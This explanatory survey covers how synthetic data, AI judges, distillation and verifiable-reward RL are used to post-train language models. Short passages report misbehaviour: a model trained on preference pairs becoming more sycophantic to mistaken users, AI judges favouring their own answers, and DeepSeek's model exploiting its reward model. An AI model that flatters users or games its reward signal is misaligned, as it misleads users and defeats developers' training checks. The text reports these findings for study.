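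Olmo 3 Think used a wider gap, with chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Ai2 had too few open reasoning models for a varied pool like UltraFeedback's to be practical. In a test on a development version, further fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long reasoning, used 125,000 pairs of this kind, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 from longer conversations.

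Using the same two models for every pair has a drawback. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single habit of style, such as using bullet points, predicts which answer is the chosen one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of the two models' answers that show the habit. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 70% of answers and the weaker one in 20%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because new pairs contain the same clue.

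Curci and colleagues raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four tests by 4.8 points by training it on judged answers from many models. When the answers to the same prompts came from a single pair of models, without a judge, the average fell by 0.1 points across the pairs they tried. This is hard to reconcile with the Tülu result, although the trained models, the pairs and the tests all differed. Using answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered some of the loss for most of the models they trained.

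The student model can also pick up behaviour that never appears in the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model 1,000 questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. Later reinforcement learning didn't reduce this rate.

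| Preference data | How often the model gave in |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All of Olmo 3 Instruct's pairs | 32% |
| Only the pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 35% |
| Those pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

Blank and colleagues found no example in the pairs of an assistant giving in to a mistaken user. But Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and training a model towards the larger model's answers and away from the smaller one's made it give in more often too. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely reduced the effect, so its source seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs had less than half the effect of training on the full set, probably because the chosen answers in those pairs came from many models.

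### Rubrics and written specifications

An overall score doesn't show which criteria the judge model applied. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, with the same kind of judge model that earlier supplied preference labels.

In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model reads a medical or scientific question with a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Each is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

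$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Suppose an answer about chest pain tells the user to call an ambulance (essential) and avoids suggesting a dangerous drug (pitfall), but doesn't ask about other symptoms (important). Its reward is 1.9/2.6, or 0.73.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which did slightly better overall. They tested this version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the rubrics:

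| What the judge saw in training, besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with a judge that had no rubric, but at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which favours models trained that way. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones works better than either alone.

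A developer can also have the judge apply one document to all prompts, as in Constitutional AI. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, from December 2024, gives a judge model the company's written safety rules and uses the judge's scores as a reward. The model in training also learns from examples of reasoning about the rules, with the rules removed from the prompt. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, much longer than the original principles, and said that Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers. Outsiders can read such documents, unlike a private collection of labels, but they can't see how the judge applies them.

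### Biased judges and shared mistakes

Some biases are easy to correct. Lee and colleagues found that AI judges, especially small ones, were influenced by which answer came first, so they had the judges compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

A judge model's preference for its own writing is harder to remove. A strong model may rank its own answer highly because the answer is better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank that each judge gave its own medical answers with the rank that other judges gave them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. Studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models from their own family and models that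 behave similarly. UltraFeedback's scores could be biased in this way, since GPT-4 wrote some of the answers it scored.

Using a second judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and people compare answers from a model trained on UltraFeedback with those of other models. The table shows how often each judge picked the UltraFeedback model:

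| Questions | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |

On all three sets, the two AI judges differed from people in the same direction. The sets contained only 266 pairs in total, but averaging the two judges would not have brought the result close to the human one on any set. Collecting more labels partly cancels out random human errors, but it does not remove a mistake that several judges share.

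### What developers still need people for

A test judged by the same AI model that labeled the training data can't reveal that model's mistakes. This is one reason Anthropic and Google had people compare their finished models, even when the models were trained on AI labels.

Experts are also still useful for setting the standard a judge applies. In the HealthBench experiment, model-written rubrics matched physicians' rubrics only when the model had a reference answer. An expert's time may therefore be better used writing one good answer or rubric, which a judge can apply to thousands of attempts, than comparing answers one pair at a time.

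Human comparisons can also train a reward model to predict a particular group's preferences. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus human comparisons from HH-RLHF, SHP and OpenAI's summarization dataset. Adding the human data raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points on tests from those three datasets, but only from 65.1% to 65.2% on WebGPT's comparisons, which neither model had trained on.

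## Instructions and conversations written by models

From late 2022, researchers had models write both the prompts and the answers for supervised fine-tuning. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model (the *student*) learns from the outputs or token probabilities of another (the *teacher*). The method made instruction data very cheap, but a new chatbot also picked up the style and some of the mistakes of whichever model had written its examples.

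### Self-Instruct: 175 tasks become 52,000

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each an instruction with one worked example. The rest of the data came from the base model GPT-3. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The software draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds. GPT-3 reads them and continues with new ones.
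2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, which has only a few possible answers. Its prompt shows 31 instructions that are already sorted.
3. GPT-3 writes examples. For most tasks it writes an input and then the answer. For a classification task it lists the possible labels first and then writes an input to fit each label.
4. The software removes bad or repetitive material and adds the remaining instructions to the pool.

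Step 3 treats classification differently because GPT-3 otherwise produced mostly examples with the same label. When it wrote sentences for a grammar checker, for instance, nearly all of them were grammatical.

The main filter in step 4 uses ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A new instruction must score below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool. "Write a poem about the moon" shares five of its six words with "Write a poem about the sea" and scores 0.83, so the software would reject it. "Write a limerick about my cat" scores 0.5 against the same instruction and would pass. The software also drops instructions that mention images or graphs, examples whose answer repeats the input, and identical inputs with different answers.

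This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The answers were short, at 19 words on average. One of the researchers then checked 200 examples by hand:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Is everything valid? | 54% |

Nearly half of the examples were therefore faulty, but training GPT-3 on them still raised its ROUGE-L score on unseen Super-NaturalInstructions tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. GPT-3 trained on a sample of T0's data scored 37.9, and an early InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

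GPT-3 wrote the examples it was then trained on, so the training can't have added much knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that before this training the model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should. The examples mainly taught it what form an answer takes and where to end it, which a model can also learn from wrong answers in the right form.

The seed tasks have stayed in use. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175, with Llama 2 and Mistral models writing the new instructions.

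### Stronger teachers

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, adapted the Self-Instruct procedure and replaced the teacher with davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. The better teacher allowed them to simplify the procedure. According to the project's notes, *Stanford Alpaca*, they wrote a new prompt that spelled out the requirements and asked for 20 instructions at once. They also stopped treating classification tasks separately and generated only one example per instruction. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500.

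Taori and colleagues used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta. In a preliminary evaluation, the resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like davinci-003. OpenAI had trained davinci-003 with human feedback, so Alpaca learned indirectly from OpenAI's contractors, although its fine-tuning data included nothing they wrote.

Many of Alpaca's instructions were easy. In April 2023, researchers at Microsoft and Peking University published Evol-Instruct, a method that used ChatGPT to make them harder, along with a model called WizardLM. ChatGPT could, for example, add a constraint, make the request more specific or require more steps of reasoning. "Name three fruits" could become "Name three fruits that grow in cold climates and explain how each survives frost." ChatGPT also wrote new, rarer requests in the same field as the originals. The software discarded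 failed rewrites, and ChatGPT answered the rest. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into about 250,000.

Rewriting instructions may not have required a model as powerful as ChatGPT. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) argues that small models write more useful variations than large ones. Prompts for writing instructions can be narrow. One in the paper asks for 50 instructions that concern the format of a response and that a short Python program could check. It rules out others, such as translating the answer into Pig Latin.

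Microsoft's Orca, from June 2023, was trained on old benchmark questions with new answers that included full explanations. The questions came from the Flan 2022 collection, whose recorded answers are often a single word or label. Microsoft added one of 16 system messages to each question, such as an instruction to think step by step and justify the answer, and collected about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4.

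### Conversations with a model on one side or both

Self-Instruct and Alpaca contain single exchanges. The cheapest source of longer conversations was ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. In *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 of these chats for around $300. Vicuna therefore learned from real users' requests and ChatGPT's replies. Using GPT-4 as the judge, LMSYS put Vicuna's quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's in what it called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

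Baize and UltraChat, also from 2023, are datasets of conversations with no human user. ChatGPT wrote both sides of Baize's roughly 100,000 conversations, each starting from a question taken from a site such as Quora or Stack Overflow. For UltraChat's approximately 1.5 million conversations, one copy of ChatGPT played the user and another played the assistant. The simulated user tended to start offering help as if it were the assistant, so its prompt had to include reminders that it was the user.

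### OpenHermes and Magpie

By late 2023 there were enough of these datasets to merge into new ones. A developer known as Teknium trained the first OpenHermes model on 242,000 examples from open datasets, and GPT-4 had written most of the examples, according to teknium's *OpenHermes-7B*. A later version, OpenHermes 2.5, used over a million examples, as Willison notes in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*. About half came from SlimOrca, an open imitation of Orca's data in which GPT-4 answers FLAN's prompts, so many of the questions came from old benchmarks.

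The model description of OpenHermes 2.5, reproduced by FriendliAI, estimates that 7% to 14% of the dataset was instructions about code. The model scored 50.7% on the programming test HumanEval, up from 43% for the previous version. Several scores unrelated to code also rose, though one benchmark score fell.

Magpie, from 2024, generates instructions without seed tasks. Its software gives a chat model only the start of the chat template, up to the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues the text by writing a user's message. The software then gives that message to the same model and records its answer. Most developers mask the user's words in fine-tuning, but a model evidently still learns enough about users from its other training to imitate one.

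Magpie drew about four million instructions from Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models and selected 300,000 examples by filtering for quality, difficulty and repetition. A Llama 3 base model fine-tuned on these did about as well as Meta's own Instruct version on some chat tests. A model judged the answers in those tests, so the results don't show whether the fine-tuned model had learned more than the Instruct models' style.

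### From the seed tasks to Olmo 3

These datasets reuse one another's prompts much more than their answers. One line of descent runs from the 175 seed tasks to the preference data for Olmo 3 Think:

| Data | Source of the prompts | Writer of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks, 2022 | Researchers | Researchers |
| Alpaca, 2023 | davinci-003, imitating the seed tasks | davinci-003 |
| Evol-Instruct, 2023 | ChatGPT, rewriting Alpaca's prompts | ChatGPT |
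| UltraFeedback, 2023 | 10,000 prompts copied from Evol-Instruct, and others | A pool of 17 models |
| Olmo 3 Think's preference data, 2025 | 32,778 prompts copied from UltraFeedback, and others | Mainly Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B |

If Ai2 drew evenly on UltraFeedback's sources, about 5,000 of the 200,000 prompts in the final mixture came through Evol-Instruct. Fewer may derive from the seed tasks, because a later release of Evol-Instruct also rewrote prompts from ShareGPT. None of the original answers remain, and the prompts have changed so much that the seeds can have had only a slight influence on the range of requests.

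### Style without the facts

Alpaca and Vicuna led many people to believe that anyone could copy ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They collected ChatGPT's replies from ShareGPT, public chat servers and an existing research dataset, and trained the models on up to 150 million tokens of these replies.

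At first the results impressed them. Crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better. The students had learned ChatGPT's style very closely:

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | A second answer from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
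| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models' knowledge had not improved. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA got 20% right before imitation training and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT got 31%. Scores for general knowledge and programming also stayed flat or fell as the imitation data grew, though larger base models did better. In one example, an imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but was completely wrong, which crowdworkers without expertise could easily miss.

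Gudibande and colleagues also tried a narrower kind of imitation, giving ChatGPT ten examples from Natural Questions and having it write 6,000 similar questions with short answers. After training on these, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27%. Part of the gain probably comes from learning to answer briefly, because the test requires an exact match with a short answer. A chatty reply can fail even if it contains the right answer, which may also explain some of the fall from 20% to 15%.

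Models trained on ChatGPT's replies inherited some useful behavior. The more replies they were trained on, the less toxic text they produced, because they had learned to decline in the same way as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model express knowledge it already has, so open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

### When skill does transfer

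Orca appeared a few weeks later and gave a different result with the same base model as Vicuna. It more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and roughly matched ChatGPT's. Orca was trained on prompts from FLAN, which include many multiple-choice questions, so it had seen more questions of this kind than Vicuna. But it also trained on six million answers, many of which set out the reasoning.

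Results in mathematics are clearer, because a confident tone doesn't help with a numerical answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with solutions written by a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The trained model solved 60% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for school students. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose by about the same amount each time the data doubled, whereas Gudibande and colleagues' models had stopped improving. An older 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 69.7% after training on 800,000 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

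The two sets of findings are compatible. The later student models started from much better base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and their training data focused on the skill being tested. A method for solving problems is also easier to learn from examples than thousands of unrelated facts, since the same steps recur in many solutions. Developers can remove wrong solutions automatically when they know the correct answer, whereas 42% of the examples that passed Self-Instruct's filters had wrong answers.

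### On-policy distillation

In all these datasets, the student learns from text that it didn't write. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, say in the third line of a calculation, it has seen no examples of how to continue from there. Each new line may take it further from anything in its training data, so the problem gets worse as answers get longer.

*On-policy distillation* avoids this by having the student write the answers. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) The teacher reads each answer and calculates the probability it would have given to every token that the student chose. In the simplest version, the reward for token $y_t$ is

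$$a_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_T$ gives the teacher's probabilities and $\pi_\theta$ the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.9, and training makes the token less likely in that context. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is 0.47 and the token becomes more likely. When the two models agree, the reward is zero.

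The average of $-a_t$ over the student's own writing estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher. This divergence penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, so the student tends to concentrate its probability on one good way of answering instead of spreading it over many. Anthropic's context distillation used the divergence in the other direction, which penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write.

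Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the process with a trick question about how many ice cubes remain whole in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalized the words that began this reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only feedback would have been that the answer was wrong.

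This detail makes training much faster. The developers of Qwen3 compared two ways to continue after distillation from fixed data, in figures that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces:

| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | Computing, in GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data from a teacher | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

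Thinking Machines Lab raised its student from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It extrapolated from the earlier trend that further training on fixed data would have needed about two million prompts in total, and estimated that this would have cost 9 to 30 times as much, depending on whether the teacher's solutions had already been paid for.

In on-policy distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's scores on the student's own answers, rather than by copying text the teacher wrote. A developer can reuse old prompts, but the new information comes from running the teacher, so there may be no dataset of answers to publish or inspect afterwards.

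The method can teach a student only about tokens that it sometimes writes, so developers usually fine-tune the student on fixed data first. For example, a model that has never seen a company's documents will not produce the facts in them for a teacher to reward. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method succeeds only when the teacher and student have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. Without both, even a teacher with higher test scores may not improve the student.

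### Several teachers for one student

Developers often find that training a model to write better code makes it worse at something else. The Chinese company Xiaomi addressed this with *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD), which the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced in January. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model. It then trained separate copies with reinforcement learning on different subjects, including mathematics, coding, web search and safety. In the last stage, the general model answered prompts from all the subjects, and each answer went to the teacher for that subject. Training could also add an ordinary reward for a correct result:

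$$A_t = a_t + \alpha A_{\text{task}}$$

Here $A_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the answer did at the task, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that term. Some teachers were trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and where Xiaomi had no specialist, it used an earlier copy of the student as the teacher.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
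| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The final model nearly matched or slightly beat its best teacher on most of the 12 tests in the report. But it gained less than a third of the possible improvement in web search and got worse at creative writing.

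Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, most of them at Xiaomi, compared the method with its alternatives on a smaller Qwen3 model. They trained one specialist each in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering, and measured how much of the gap between the starting model and the specialists each method closed:

| Method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 88% |
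| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 33% |

MOPD's lead over fine-tuning on fixed answers came mostly from software engineering, where MOPD closed 95% of the gap and fine-tuning closed 65%. Fine-tuning did slightly better at following instructions. Software tasks took up to 50 turns, which gives early mistakes more chance to build up, so the result fits the usual explanation for why fixed data falls short.

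A more capable teacher can make the student perform worse. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a far larger Qwen3 model that had a different starting point. The student scored 54.5% on AIME 2026 before distillation. The original specialist had raised that score to 65.3%, but the larger model lowered it to 51.6%. When the loss used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score dropped below 1%. The large model gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the student received mainly penalties.

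In a second round, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the finished student and distilled again. This closed 99% of the original gap, up from 94% after the first round.

Other developers soon adopted the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation entirely replaced DeepSeek's earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten teachers for that model. Nvidia used two rounds of on-policy distillation for its largest model, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Of the two later models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), only Super had an on-policy distillation stage. According to Lambert, OpenAI's latest GPT models also used the method.

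The versions differ in how much they take from the teachers and in how the teachers were trained. DeepSeek-V4 and the twelve-teacher method in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) use the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, so the student also learns about tokens it didn't choose. *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven specialists using only the probability of each token the student wrote, so there is much less data to store and send. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for semiconductor engineering, uses four teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

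The student may not need to write the text itself. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites an experiment in which carefully tuned distillation from fixed data matched MOPD, and simply merging the specialists' parameters achieved most of the gain. Ma and colleagues' own results show how much tuning can matter, since one way of merging the same specialists closed 33% of the gap and another closed 86%.

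## Reasoning traces and tasks that can be checked

The specialist teachers in multi-teacher distillation learned much of their skill from problems with known answers. Training on such a problem doesn't require a written solution, because the model writes its own attempts and a program checks them. Many of the mathematics problems derive from two 2021 datasets that included worked solutions, which this kind of training doesn't use.

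### GSM8K and MATH

GSM8K has 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how contractors wrote them for OpenAI. The contractors could start from questions generated by GPT-3 or use them unchanged, so the dataset may be partly model-written. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the researchers repaired or discarded any where the answers differed.

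In one problem, a kennel keeps three German shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms. The solver must work out how much food the dogs need in a week, which is 147 kilograms.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 harder problems from American school competitions. Every solution puts its final answer in a box, and rules treat equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same, so a program can mark an answer by reading the box. A model can therefore write pages of working first without losing points, whereas on SQuAD it lost points for answering in a sentence.

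Models in 2021 solved between 3% and 7% of the problems in MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that reaching 40% by increasing model size alone would take about $10^{35}$ parameters. Four years later, DeepSeek's R1 solved 97.3% of MATH-500, which consists of 500 of the test problems.

Cobbe and colleagues already used automatic marking to make training data. They had a fine-tuned GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one by whether its final number was correct, and trained a second model, the *verifier*, to predict the marks. On a new problem, the software generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. But like other learned reward models, the verifier sometimes gave wrong solutions high ratings. Results got worse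 when it chose among more than 400 solutions, probably because the larger pool contained more of these.

Developers of later datasets reused MATH and GSM8K heavily. Li and colleagues reconstructed which post-training datasets were derived from which others, and found 19 derived directly from MATH and 14 from GSM8K. NuminaMath, which developed out of these two, has 13 direct derivatives. FLAN, the most reused general dataset, has 7.

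### Reinforcement learning with a checker

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, still using a learned reward model to score the solutions. Later that year, *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training in which an answer earns a reward only if it passes an automatic check.

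Suppose that a model writes four solutions to the kennel problem:

| Solution | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 15 and 6 kilograms a day and multiplies by 7 | 147 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Ignores how many dogs there are (35 + 21) | 56 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Forgets that there are three shepherds, and how much bulldogs eat (35 + 14) | 49 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Stops after one day | 21 | 0 | −0.58 |

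The answers 56 and 49 are mistakes that versions of GPT-3 really made on this problem. The *advantage* measures how much better a solution did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$ and $G$ is the number of solutions. In the example, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then changes the model's parameters to increase the average over the group of

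$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the solution's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. A positive advantage rewards raising the probability, and a negative one rewards lowering it. The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between the two limits, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the correct solution earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely. The last term is the KL penalty, as in RLHF.

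*DeepSeekMath* introduced this method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The older algorithm PPO uses a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate, so it needs no second model.

Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training fully rewards faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer and penalizes good steps in a failed attempt. On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback but requires a teacher model.

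If all the solutions in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a filter that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong solution. A problem is therefore useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Developers need harder problems as their models improve, whereas written demonstrations don't stop being useful in this way.

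Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving more weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If one solution in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for each right solution when half are right. Without the division, the figures are 0.94 and 0.5. Some researchers leave out the division, but the model then learns less from hard problems it has only just begun to solve.

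For Tülu 3, RLVR was a short final stage with modest effects. Ai2 trained the model on GSM8K and MATH problems and on instructions with constraints that a program can check. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% and its MATH score from 42.0% to 43.7%, but its average over 12 tests rose by only 0.4 points, and safety fell slightly. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's scores made the results worse.

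### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek centred its training on tasks that can be checked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any fine-tuning on examples. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, earning one reward for a correct answer and another for marking off its reasoning from the answer. During training, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait".

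R1-Zero learned this without demonstrations, but it started from a base model whose pretraining data, according to DeepSeek, included a lot of mathematics and code. The model could therefore already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. The data also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

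R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, was hard to read, and wrote poorly on general subjects. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages:

1. R1-Zero solved several thousand problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable solutions. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The base model learned from this small starting set. DeepSeek's figure is far below the 100,000 or more starting examples in Lambert's account.
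2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks followed, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered accuracy.
3. The resulting model wrote several solutions to each problem in a larger collection. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all, and added about 200,000 examples that had nothing to do with reasoning. It used the combined set for supervised fine-tuning.
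4. In a last round of reinforcement learning, checkers marked the reasoning tasks and reward models scored everything else.

R1's use of "I" in its reasoning comes from the starting set. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, but DeepSeek thought users would prefer "I". DeepSeek warns that this style can lead people to trust the model too much, and that it reflects the company's design choices more than humanlike intelligence.

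DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them. Contest websites didn't publish the tests for more than 7,000 programming problems, so DeepSeek used one of its older models to write programs that generated test inputs. It kept the tests that known correct programs passed and that exposed faults in programs known to be wrong.

### The chat data in R1

About a fifth of the large fine-tuning set consisted of ordinary requests:

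| Subject | Examples | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and logic | 20,519 | 3% | 2% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 6% |

The general examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of them from the fine-tuning data of its existing chat model, DeepSeek-V3, but doesn't say how many. For certain tasks, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote reasoning to go before the answer.

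The scores after each stage show what this material and the final stage added:

| Test | R1-Zero | After the starting set | After reasoning RL | After the large set | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
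| Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 ended up only slightly better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics and worse at the science questions. It improved mostly at following instructions and chatting. Its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose most in the last stage, by 25 points, when the main addition was preference rewards. The reward model for helpfulness had been trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3. AlpacaEval also uses a model as its judge, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the two judges share.

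DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model started to exploit the reward model.

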